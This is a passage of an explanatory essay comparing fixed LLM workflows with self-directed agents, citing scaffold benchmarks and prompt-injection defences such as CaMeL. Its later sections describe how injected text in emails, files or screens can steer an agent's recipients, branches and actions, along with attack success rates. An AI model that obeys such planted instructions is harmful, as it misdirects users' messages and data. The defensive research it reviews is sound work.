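The last route is through the content of a step, which can vary without changing the control flow. A workflow may always end by sending one email to the customer who wrote in, but that email could apologise for a leaking kettle or admit legal liability for it.

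This is probably the most common route. Tang and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to sort their 6,003 n8n templates by the main task each one gave its model. Text generation was the most common at 31%, followed by information extraction at 18%. Classification, which produces the labels that flowcharts show, accounted for under 10%. The researchers checked 200 cases by hand and found that DeepSeek had sorted 192 correctly.

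Generated code can have wider effects than a generated message. One step of a workflow might have a model write a script to clean up a spreadsheet, and the next step might run it. The flowchart shows two boxes in a straight line, but the script can contain its own loops and branches, and it can delete rows. Unless something restricts what the script may do, the fixed path guarantees only that a script will run.

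### Counting the paths

A fixed control flow limits the model to choosing among paths the developer has set. For example, a workflow with five decision points, each with four branches that later rejoin, allows 4^5 = 1,024 paths. Choosing one of four options takes two bits of information, so a model that makes all five choices selects a path with ten bits of output.

This is a real limit. The workflow has only 20 branches, and four well-chosen test runs can cover all of them, although testing every combination would take 1,024 runs. An autonomous agent that picks one of five tools in each of 20 rounds has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences of tool choices, not counting differences in what it passes to the tools.

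Loops quickly weaken the limit. If a model's verdict can send the work back through all five decision points, with a maximum of three passes, the number of paths rises from 1,024 to about 1.07 billion. The number of paths also doesn't measure how much each choice matters. Four of the five choices might affect the tone of a letter, while the fifth determines whether the shop pays.

Free-form values remove even this bound. A refund of up to £50 in whole pence has 5,001 possible values, or just over 12 bits, so that one number gives the model more options than all five decision points together. A 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words has 10^300 possible versions, though most are nonsense. The workflow still has 1,024 paths, but a list of them no longer describes everything the system might do. Code can restore a bound on the money by capping the refund at £50, but no simple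 cap can limit what a message says.

### Marking judgments as "infer"

If judgment will enter a workflow anyway, developers can at least mark where it does. *Workflow as Knowledge*, published in July 2026, proposes a notation with two words. "Derive" marks a value that code computes from information the workflow already has, so anyone can test and repeat the computation. "Infer" marks a judgment by a language model. Each "infer" must specify what the model may see, what it should decide and what type of answer it may return. The system then validates and stores the answer. The model can't use tools or take outside actions unless an explicit policy permits it.

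In a simplified version of the notation, the refund for a faulty kettle would look like this:

```
percentage = infer("How bad is the fault?", from message)
refund     = derive(price × percentage)
if refund > 50: send to staff
otherwise:      pay
```

The condition in the third line tests a number derived from the model's percentage, though it looks as mechanical as any other line of code. *Workflow as Knowledge* therefore also calls for a stored link between each inference and any branch it influences. Someone who asks why £45 went out without approval could follow the link back to the model's answer of 75% and to a record of the model's input for that answer. If a reviewer later disputes the 75%, the system can keep the old answer, add the new one, and recompute everything that depended on it.

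All this makes the model's influence easier to see but doesn't reduce it. *Workflow as Knowledge* describes the split as "a semantic and architectural boundary, not a security proof". Only the executor, the program that runs the workflow, can take a branch or trigger an action. But if the model answered 75% when the right answer was 90%, the executor would still pay without approval, and the notation would correctly mark and record the model's wrong answer.

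The right word isn't always obvious. Suppose a workflow has to find the next unresolved question in a discussion. If it keeps an explicit list of open questions, code can derive the next one. If the step requires judging which questions remain unresolved in substance, it is an inference. The notation usefully forces the developer to make this choice openly, but the developer can still choose badly.

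The longest example in *Workflow as Knowledge*, which reviews claims in a draft article, is stricter than the refund workflow. Code first checks that a claim has the required fields and sources, and a model then gives it one of five labels, such as "supported" or "overstated". The article's author sees the label and decides whether to accept it, revise the claim, defer the matter or refer it to a panel. Code branches on the author's decision, never directly on the model's label. The model still has some influence because its label may sway the author.

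*Workflow as Knowledge* is a conceptual proposal, and nobody has yet built it or tested whether such records help reviewers find mistakes. The records would also take up storage and attention, because a busy workflow would produce many inferences that nobody needs to review.

### How often model output reaches an action

Tang and colleagues provide the best available count of how often model output leads to action in workflows. In each of the 6,003 templates, their software followed the connections from every model step for up to six steps and searched for an external action, such as sending a message or writing to a database. It also recorded any steps in between.

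| What the template contains | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A path from a model to an external action, through at least one logic, parsing or checking step | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| A path from a model to an external action, with no such step | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| A path from a model to an external action, through human approval | 167 | 2.8% |
| A model, but no path from it to an external action | 1,363 | 22.7% |
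| No model step that the software could trace | 372 | 6.2% |

The first two rows add up to 68.3%, so in about two-thirds of the templates a model's output can reach an external action without human approval. Only 2.8% contain an approval step before the action. One of these sends text improved by a model to a reviewer by Slack or email, publishes it if the reviewer approves, and refers it to a manager if nobody answers in time.

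The 41.8% in the first row is less reassuring than it may sound, because many of the steps in between check nothing. Tang and colleagues count a step that only extracts data from the model's answer in the same way as one that tests whether the answer is acceptable. Error handling is also sparse. The researchers could link some form of it to a model's output in 684 templates, or 11%, and the most common forms were settings that retry a failed step or carry on regardless. These settings respond when a step fails, but a wrong amount in a valid format usually causes no failure.

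The low figure for human approval probably understates how often people are involved. The software required strong evidence of an approval step, such as the phrase "wait for approval", and could not detect approval outside the template, as when someone reads a saved Gmail draft before sending it. The figure can also overstate how much of a template is subject to approval, because one path with an approval step is enough to put the whole template in the third row.

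Templates are also an imperfect guide to the systems that people run. Many are tutorials or demonstrations, and whoever downloads one can add an approval step before using it. Companies keep most of their production workflows private. The dataset counts each template once, however many people use it. A template shows which paths exist, but not how often each one runs or how often the model is wrong. An "external action" may be a payment or a new row in a spreadsheet. The study is therefore good evidence that workflow designers routinely connect model output to actions, but weak evidence about how much harm results.

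### Testing narrow judgments

Defenders of workflows can accept all of this and reply that judgment is easier to manage in small pieces. The shop can collect 500 old messages, ask staff to label them, and compare the model's labels with theirs. If the model agrees 95% of the time, the margin of error is about two percentage points. The test takes minutes, involves no real payments, and shows which messages the model mislabeled. To measure an autonomous agent equally well, the shop would need 500 complete runs with simulated tools and some way to grade them. When a run failed, the developer would often have to search a long log for the step that caused the failure.

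*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* supports this reply with design guidelines. It recommends giving a step to a model mainly when checking the result takes much less work than producing it. The model should state the properties the check needs in a form that code can read, supply evidence that doesn't rely on its own opinion, and be free to stop and ask for help. For effects that are both irreversible and hard to check, the paper recommends human approval or no model at all. The refund percentage for a faulty kettle is hard to check, and a payment is hard to take back, so by this standard a person should approve such refunds whatever their size. The guidelines come from a conceptual model, and no experiment has yet tested them.

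The reply is largely right, but the benefit comes more from asking the model narrow questions than from fixing the control flow. Agents produce logs too, and a developer can stop a recorded run at any point and test what the model does next. Workflows make this easier because each step receives similar inputs every time, whereas an agent may reach the same decision after many different conversations.

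A typed answer can still be wrong. A format check can confirm that "late" is one of the four permitted labels, but not that the parcel's lateness was the main complaint. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* cites measurements by Dhage in which checking an agent's plan against a fixed format, before any tool ran, made most of the tested set-ups fully reproducible. A reproducible system can still give the same wrong answer every time, although a consistent error is easier to find.

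As the email summaries illustrate, each step can also score well on its own test while the workflow fails because one step leaves out what the next one needs. Developers therefore need to test some whole runs as well.

Hart's penumbra causes a different problem for testing. Staff will agree on most of the 500 messages but disagree about some, including the one about the kettle. Those messages have no correct label to compare with the model's, because the shop hasn't decided what it wants. The test is still useful because it shows the shop the disagreement before a model decides thousands of such cases.

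The shop can then write the missing rule. It might have the first model step report every reason the customer gives, and let code pay the largest refund. The kettle message gives all three reasons. "Unwanted" alone is worth £52, above the £50 limit, so a member of staff will check this refund whatever percentage the model assigns to the leak. The model still has to recognise the three reasons, and the staff member can confirm them by reading two sentences.

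## The case for letting capable models direct themselves

If a model already makes the important judgments inside a workflow, a developer may gain little by having code choose the steps around them. Some agent developers go further and argue that fixed steps do harm, because a workflow contains only the paths its developer thought of and the model never gets to try a better one it could have found. They expect that structure added to help a weak model will eventually limit more capable ones.

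### The bitter lesson

The argument goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

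Sutton says that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term" but then reaches a plateau, and that the breakthrough comes from search and learning on a larger scale. He thinks researchers keep making the mistake of relying on built-in knowledge because they treat computing power as fixed, when it is about to become much cheaper.

A workflow looks like built-in knowledge of this kind. Its developer knows roughly how a person would do the task and writes that down as a series of steps. If the analogy holds, the workflow may beat a self-directed agent this year and lose to one later.

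The analogy is loose. A research field can wait 20 years for a better method, but a shop that needs to handle refunds this winter has to use the models available now. The essay is also about performance, and doesn't address how to stop a system from doing something forbidden. And the chess program's search was control flow in ordinary code. Sutton objects to building in knowledge of the subject, but would keep "meta-methods", such as search, that improve with more computation. The voting scheme that Meyerson and colleagues used on the Towers of Hanoi is one such method, because it becomes more accurate with more votes. The bitter lesson therefore counts against a script that prescribes how to investigate a bug, but not against every loop a developer codes.

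### Recovery that no designer wrote down

The way models are trained is a reason to expect the same pattern in agents. AI companies now train models partly by letting them attempt tasks in an agent loop and rewarding success. Suppose a coding model runs tests that fail because a software package is missing. In some attempts the model reads the error message, installs the package and continues, and training makes that behaviour more likely. Over many thousands of attempts, the model can learn responses to failures that no developer listed.

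A workflow that edits the code, tests it and submits it has no step for installing a missing package. The developer can add one, but usually only after seeing the workflow fail. A more general step, such as "fix whatever went wrong", would cover this and many other problems, but only by handing control back to the model.

People who build agents at Anthropic have made this argument from experience. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), by Lance Martin, describes harnesses as sets of assumptions about what Claude can't do, which "grow stale as Claude gets more capable". An Anthropic agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early when it neared the limit on how much text the model can read at once. The developers made the harness clear the conversation to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't finish early, so the resets became "dead weight". *The Latticework* (2026), a reading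 digest, quotes Anthropic's Prithvi Rajasekaran making almost the same point about a different harness. Rajasekaran advises developers to test the assumption behind each component, since it may already be wrong or soon become outdated.

Anthropic also reports results on BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find information on the web. A harness would normally send every tool result back to the model in full. When Claude Opus 4.6 could write code to filter the results first, its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. On the same benchmark, Anthropic let models summarise their own past work and continue from the summary. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however much room it had for this, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%.

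The same difference appeared in a Pokémon game that let models keep notes. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, mostly recording what characters said, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files, including one of lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges.

These results show that stronger models make better use of freedom. They are weaker evidence that freedom works better than good structure, because the summary and Pokémon comparisons are between models, rather than between self-direction and a well-designed alternative. The filtering result comes closer to that test, but the model gained a tool as well as control over a decision. Anthropic also sells the model, so it benefits if customers rely on it more. It still recommends some structure, in the form of dedicated tools for actions that are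 hard to reverse, so that the harness can hold those actions until a user confirms them.

### The prediction that follows

If this case is right, the benefit of structure should shrink as models improve, and may eventually turn negative. The benefit is a model's score with the structure minus its score without it on the same tasks.

Scores can't go above 100%, which makes it harder to compare how much a structure helps weaker and stronger models. A structure that prevents half of all failures adds 30 points to a model that scores 40% without it but only five points to one that scores 90%, even though it is equally effective in both cases. So it helps to look at the share of failures a structure removes as well as the points it adds.

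Results from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, fit the prediction fairly well. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on its scaffold, a range of 20 points. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%, a range of 4.4 points. The 100% ceiling on scores doesn't fully explain the narrower range, because the best scaffold had 30% fewer failures than the worst for the older model and only 16% fewer for the newer ones. But the survey lists six scaffolds for the older model and only three for the newer ones, which would itself tend to make the older model's range wider.

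Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, avoided that problem by comparing the same two scaffolds across models. OpenHands, an elaborate coding agent, outperformed a minimal loop called mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. In their own tests on larger tasks, such as generating whole programs, Hu and colleagues found the reverse pattern, with only the more capable models able to use a complex scaffold reliably.

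Weak models can gain a lot from scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds built by other models raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy by 27.5 points. The dispute is about whether the most capable models also benefit.

### A direct test on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, put the prediction on record before collecting any data. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, which require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next one up. Five models attempted each question three times under each of three scaffolds:

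- ReAct is the ordinary agent loop.
- Planner-actor-rater has the model write a short plan, carry it out in a second role, and judge the answer in a third. If the rater isn't satisfied, the cycle repeats.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a detailed plan without using any tools. A fresh call to the same model then carries it out.

These are the accuracy figures for the harder level, leaving out runs that a fault in Anthropic's service disrupted:

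| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models. On the easier questions, the prediction held within the Claude family. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, the weakest of the three, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest Claude model gained the most from structure.

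The weakest model, Haiku, sometimes did much worse with structure. On the easier questions, its accuracy fell from 46% with ReAct to 23% with planner-then-executor. This is the opposite of the usual view that structure helps weak models and hinders strong ones.

Starace offers two explanations for the result with Opus and can't decide between them. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the tasks are hard. Or Opus may have been so close to its maximum score on the easier questions that no scaffold could make much difference.

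The study also found that on the harder questions, averaged over the five models, ReAct made 22.0 tool calls per attempt, planner-actor-rater 8.8 and planner-then-executor 6.4. Among attempts that ran into a tool error, 38% still ended in a correct answer with ReAct, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. This counts against the claim that capable models recover best when left alone, because ReAct is the loosest scaffold and had the lowest rate. But the measure counts any correct answer that follows an error, so a scaffold that produces more correct answers for some other reason will also score better on it. ReAct also had the lowest overall accuracy, at 57% against 66% for planner-actor-rater and 63% for planner-then-executor, with disrupted runs counted as wrong.

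### What the GAIA result can support

The ReAct agent used a web browser that keeps its state between calls, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Every comparison with ReAct, including the 28-point gap, therefore mixes the effect of structure with the effect of tools. The browser may also partly explain the difference in tool calls, since browsing page by page can take many calls.

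The two planning scaffolds did have identical tools, and the difference between them on the harder questions shrinks up the Claude range, from 26 points for Haiku to 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus. This fits the original prediction better than the headline result does. But it compares two structures, so it suggests that the choice of plan format matters less for strong Claude models, not that they can do without one. Gemini, also a strong model, still did 11 points better with planner-then-executor.

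Starace ran every model with reasoning mode off. Writing a plan lets a model think before it acts, so the planning scaffolds may have restored some of the reasoning this setting removed. A model that reasons at length before each action might gain less from a separate planner.

In 314 disrupted runs, all with a Claude model in one of the two planning scaffolds, Anthropic's service returned an error code that the company's own software library couldn't read. Opus's gap is 28 points if these runs are excluded and 14 if they are counted as wrong answers. The true figure is probably somewhere between, which is still a large effect for the strongest Claude model in the study.

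A more basic limit is that none of these scaffolds takes control from the model as a workflow does. Code fixes the order of planner, actor and rater, but the model writes the plan, chooses every tool call and, as rater, decides whether the work is finished. The study is good evidence that some strong models benefit from a prompt to plan and check their work, but it gives no evidence that code would have chosen better next steps.

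### Playbooks for a phone agent

Another 2026 study, *MAPLE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues), points the other way. It describes an agent that operates Android apps from screenshots. Before each action, the model predicts how the screen will change. Afterwards, the system compares the result with the prediction and extracts a general rule, such as what a particular icon does. It stores these rules in a playbook and gives the model the relevant ones in later tasks. Although nobody writes the playbook by hand, the model still receives instructions in advance on how to proceed.

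The researchers compared MAPLE with a simpler agent that had the same basic prompts but no playbook, working memory or predictions. The benchmark, MobileWorld, has 161 tasks that take about 28 steps on average:

| Model | Simpler agent | MAPLE | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 14.3% | 28.0% | +13.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25.5% | 28.0% | +2.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Lite | 31.7% | 39.1% | +7.5 |
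| Gemini-3-Flash | 53.4% | 60.3% | +6.8 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 62.7% | 59.6% | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 0.0 |

The four weaker models all improved with the playbook, but the two strongest did not. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "smart wandering": strong models explore an unfamiliar screen until they find a way through, and the playbook cuts this exploration short. If they are right, this is a clear example of imposed structure interfering with learned recovery. Runs did get shorter, from 21.7 steps to 20.4 for Gemini-3.6-Flash.

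But the study doesn't test this explanation. Opus 4.8 also took fewer steps with MAPLE and did no worse. The prompt ranks playbook tips below everything else, including what the model can see on the screen, so the tips are hardly a rigid constraint. Gemini-3.6-Flash lost only five tasks out of 161, a difference that could easily be due to chance. MAPLE still improved both of the strongest models on AndroidWorld, an easier benchmark. The study therefore supports the claim that structure can stop helping, but gives little reason to think that it becomes harmful.

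Another of its experiments complicates the prediction for models at the low end of ability. MAPLE lowered Gemini-3-Flash-Lite's success rate from 29.2% to 22.4% when the model had very little room to reason, but raised it from 31.7% to 39.1% when the reasoning budget was large. Haiku's trouble with detailed plans on GAIA looks similar. A model apparently needs some ability before it can use guidance, and only later becomes good enough to do without it. If so, the benefit of structure would rise and then fall as ability increases, and it would peak at a higher level of ability on harder tasks. This would also explain why elaborate scaffolds helped only the stronger models in Hu and colleagues' tests on whole programs.

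### Procedures a model could have devised for itself

The strongest evidence that structure still helps frontier models comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. Agents score higher by completing levels in fewer actions, measured against a reference number for each level. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared a general agent built on OpenAI's Codex with one specialised for these games.

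The specialised agent filed its observations by level and attempt, had to keep a written description of how the game worked, and relied on a script to restart lost games. It had no extra information about any game's rules. The general agent had the tools to file observations and keep notes in the same way, but it had to think of doing so itself.

| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Specialised agent | Gap in points | Share of the shortfall removed |
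|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57 | 53.19 | 25.6 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.45 | 71.11 | 20.7 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.81 | 92.24 | 21.4 | 73% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.59 | 97.85 | 8.3 | 79% |

The specialised agent's advantage falls from 25.6 points to 8.3, much as predicted. However, the share of the distance to a perfect score that it made up, shown in the last column, more than doubles. As the model improved, the structure became more effective, but there were fewer points left to gain.

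The table also contains the best support for Sutton's view. Moving from the weakest configuration to the strongest raised the general agent's score by 62 points, more than twice the largest gain from specialisation. Rodionov connects the study to the bitter lesson and accepts that stronger models may eventually devise such procedures themselves. But developers can only use the best model available at the time, and with the best model in this study, the specialised agent still scored higher. It also used about 70% more computation, by a measure based on the price of the text processed, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

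A smaller experiment in the same study moved only one decision from the model to code. The general agent's instructions already told it to restart a game after losing. Rodionov took a slightly improved version of this agent, had a script do the restarting, and told the model not to, without adding any facts about the game. With GPT-5.6-sol at extra high effort, the score rose from 77.3 to 84.6 while computation rose by 11%. At maximum effort, it rose from 91.0 to 93.3. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the score rose more, from 34.9 to 45.9, but computation tripled, so it's harder to say what caused the gain.

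The slightly improved version differed from the original only in instructing the agent to stop and report when it was unsure. When it stopped, a script simply reminded it of its goal and prompted it to continue. This raised the average score in all four ARC-AGI-3 comparisons and in seven of eight maze comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of practical command-line tasks, the changes had no consistent direction, ranging from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. Rodionov tested the specialised agent only on ARC-AGI-3, so its large advantage may not carry over to other work.

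Giving the agent a simple procedure also made a large difference in the MAPLE study. With Gemini-3-Flash, the simpler agent completed 14 of the 44 tasks that required asking the user for missing information. Given three written rules about when to ask, it completed 23. It could already ask questions without the rules, but it often searched the phone or guessed instead.

### Why the best structure varies

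Structure may continue to help because it supplies computation as well as advice. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model that can carry out every step of a procedure may still be unable to represent the whole procedure at once. Similarly, most people can do each step of a long multiplication but need paper to complete it. If this holds for large models, a better model can handle longer procedures alone, but some will still exceed its capacity.

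The evidence comes from models that the researchers trained from scratch on matching brackets and on Sokoban, a maze-like puzzle game. Frontier agents can reason for longer than those models, and they can also take notes and write programs, so they can often record their intermediate work without outside help.

A result in *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why no single structure is likely to be the right one. The paper compared five leading open-source scaffolds on the 300 bug reports in SWE-bench Lite, using the same model throughout. The best scaffold solved 147, while 184 were solved by at least one scaffold and only 52 by all five. The best scaffold therefore missed 37 problems that another scaffold solved, about a fifth of the 184.

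The model was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and is very weak by current standards, so the size of the effect could be quite different today. Part of the effect is also luck, because models sample their responses, so five runs of the same scaffold would together solve more problems than one run.

Hao and colleagues conclude that scaffolds designed by people cap performance, and the 37 missed problems do look like such a cap. But the model solved those problems under other scaffolds, with different prompts, tools and sequences of work, rather than without a scaffold. A model that directs itself could in principle solve all 184, but only if it can tell which way of working suits each bug and notice when it has picked the wrong one.

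## What a fixed control flow still guarantees

Studies of scaffolds mostly measure how many tasks an agent completes. A developer may also want assurance that a system can never do certain things, and may accept a lower success rate in return. A fixed workflow can't eliminate the model's influence, because the model still makes judgments within the steps. Research on prompt injection gives the clearest evidence of what a fixed workflow can still guarantee, because attackers try to exploit the model's influence.

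### Prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when a model reads outside text, such as an email or a web page, and wrongly treats part of it as instructions. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the user's request and the outside text reach the model as a single stream. Nobody has found a reliable way to make a model follow the request and treat the outside text only as information.

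Developers can train models to resist such text, or use another model to screen it. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks still fails as security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. Newer models resist known attacks much better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 949 cases each, with no defence outside the model. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1 and in none with GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that this result doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because large tests with attackers who adapt to the model have found some successful attacks on every frontier model tested.

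### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, takes a different approach. It assumes that outside text will sometimes fool a model and limits what the fooled model can cause. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

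1. A planning model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't seen any emails.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes every tool call.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools. This reading model returns a value, such as an email address, which the planning model never sees.
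4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

The program for Bob's reminder might look like this:

```
email   = latest_email()
address = reading_model("What is Bob's address?", email)
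send(to=address, text="Don't forget we're meeting tomorrow.")
```

The address comes from an email, so the interpreter labels it untrusted. If the user doesn't already trust the address, the system can ask the user before sending the message.

In CaMeL, a trusted model, rather than a developer, writes the control flow. The code ensures that the planning model finishes the program before any outside text can reach it. CaMeL therefore separates control from untrusted data, but not from intelligence.

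### Why fixing the control flow was not enough

In 2023, Willison proposed the split between a planning model and a reading model, without the labels. The program above illustrates a gap that Debenedetti and colleagues found in that design. The email can't add a fourth line to the program, so the assistant won't delete a file or send a second message. But the email still supplies the address, so its author can influence where the reminder goes.

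*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-flow integrity from data-flow security. A system has control-flow integrity if the planner alone fixes which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. It has data-flow security if untrusted data can't manipulate the contents of those calls or the values that the conditions test. Splitting the models provides only control-flow integrity. It therefore secures fixed paths, but not the other two parts of a clean separation, independent routing and independent content.

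The gap in routing grows with the number of branches. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it must write a branch for each situation that might arise. The average program had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo, a standard prompt-injection benchmark with 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks. Misleading content on a screen could make the longer programs take a branch meant for a different situation, and cross-checks with a second model didn't reliably prevent this.

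A fixed program can even give full control back to the data it reads. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, one of which asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In some runs, the planning model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool. This control flow was complete before the program read anything, but the file's contents determined which branches ran.

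The same study shows how much protection each layer adds. Garby and colleagues examined 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack. In 97, the attack needed a tool or file that a program for the task would not normally use, so planning in advance was usually enough to stop it. In the other 47, the attack could succeed through calls the program might make anyway. CaMeL resisted 617 of 622 completed attack runs across two models with the data policies off, and all 588 with them on.

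On this test, fixing the control flow stopped most of the attacks, and the policies stopped the last 1%. But the benchmark used only nine attacks, and a real attacker who could guess the program might target the values it passes.

### What else the guarantee depends on

The labels protect the user only if the interpreter tracks them correctly. Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking, including around branches that a program skips and retries after an error. They designed a programming language for agents and used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to rule out this class of flaw. The developer still has to label the data sources correctly and put the right checks on each tool.

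The guarantee can also fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which one agent calls another. The calling agent may include an untrusted value in its request, and the second agent's planning model then treats the whole request as trusted. They address this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% of the time when each agent was protected individually, and never with separate channels. An ordinary workflow has the same weakness wherever it pastes one model's output into the next model's prompt.

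CaMeL's policies are also limited to checking one call at a time. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, note that such policies can't naturally require something to happen eventually, for example that a security agent resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Their system translates the planning model's program into a diagram of possible states and checks the paths through it before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the program. The method treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe programs.

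This is a real advantage of writing the control flow down, since an autonomous agent has no complete program to inspect.

### Giving up arbitrary tasks

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state a general principle for such systems. Once an agent has read untrusted text, its design must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can give reliable guarantees. They therefore propose six designs that gain security by limiting the tasks an agent can do:

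| Design | Restriction | What untrusted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action runs, if the request itself is untrusted |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any results | The contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for that document |
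| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted values by name, without seeing them | The values |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | The values, and which existing branch runs |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The database query that the prompt produced |

Untrusted text still has some influence in every row, but the designer knows what it can affect. If an assistant plans to read today's calendar and email the schedule to the user's boss, text in the calendar can change the email's contents but not its recipient.

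The loss of usefulness is clearest for a coding agent that needs to learn how to use someone else's software. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, highlights the safest design the researchers consider. A reading model converts the documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of perhaps no more than 30 characters. The coding agent sees only that list, without the explanations and examples that a programmer often needs most. Willison wonders whether even a 30-character name is short enough to be safe.

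### The cost in completed tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the reported losses from CaMeL and FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, are as high as 30% on AgentDojo. Results vary widely between reruns, partly because the reruns use different models, tasks and policies.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL solved 67% to 71% of the banking tasks with its data policies off and 37.5% with them on. Some tasks require actions that a strict policy forbids, such as paying a bill with details from an untrusted file. The drop is large, though the figures are imprecise because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times.

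*SecureClaw* (2026) reports results for an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL solved only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, a rival defence that keeps the ordinary agent loop, solved 59 and let few attacks through. This suggests that an agent can get most of the protection, and solve more tasks, without fixing the whole control flow in advance.

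Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect of a fixed control flow alone by running CaMeL without data policies on 112 multi-step professional tasks. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any. To get reasonable results, the researchers had to document the format of every output in advance. Better models seem to plan around such problems more easily, though the pattern across the five wasn't perfectly regular.

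Operating a computer is harder to plan in advance. Foerster and colleagues took 109 tasks from OSWorld that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve without protection. Their version of CaMeL solved 28% of these in one attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. To benefit from the extra attempts, a user would need some way to tell which one had worked.

Even these results may overstate how well the approach works. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. Its own 60 tasks all do. For example, a checkout page might tell the agent to log in first. Three of the four models in the main comparison solved between 52% and 60% of these tasks without a defence, but none of the four solved any with CaMeL. No attack succeeded either, but that means little when the system completes no tasks. The models were old,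 and a better planner might foresee more of these changes, but it still couldn't respond to one it had missed.

Other defences share this problem with CaMeL. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 works on defences and finds that most of the defences can't support tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads.

### How often such systems ask a person

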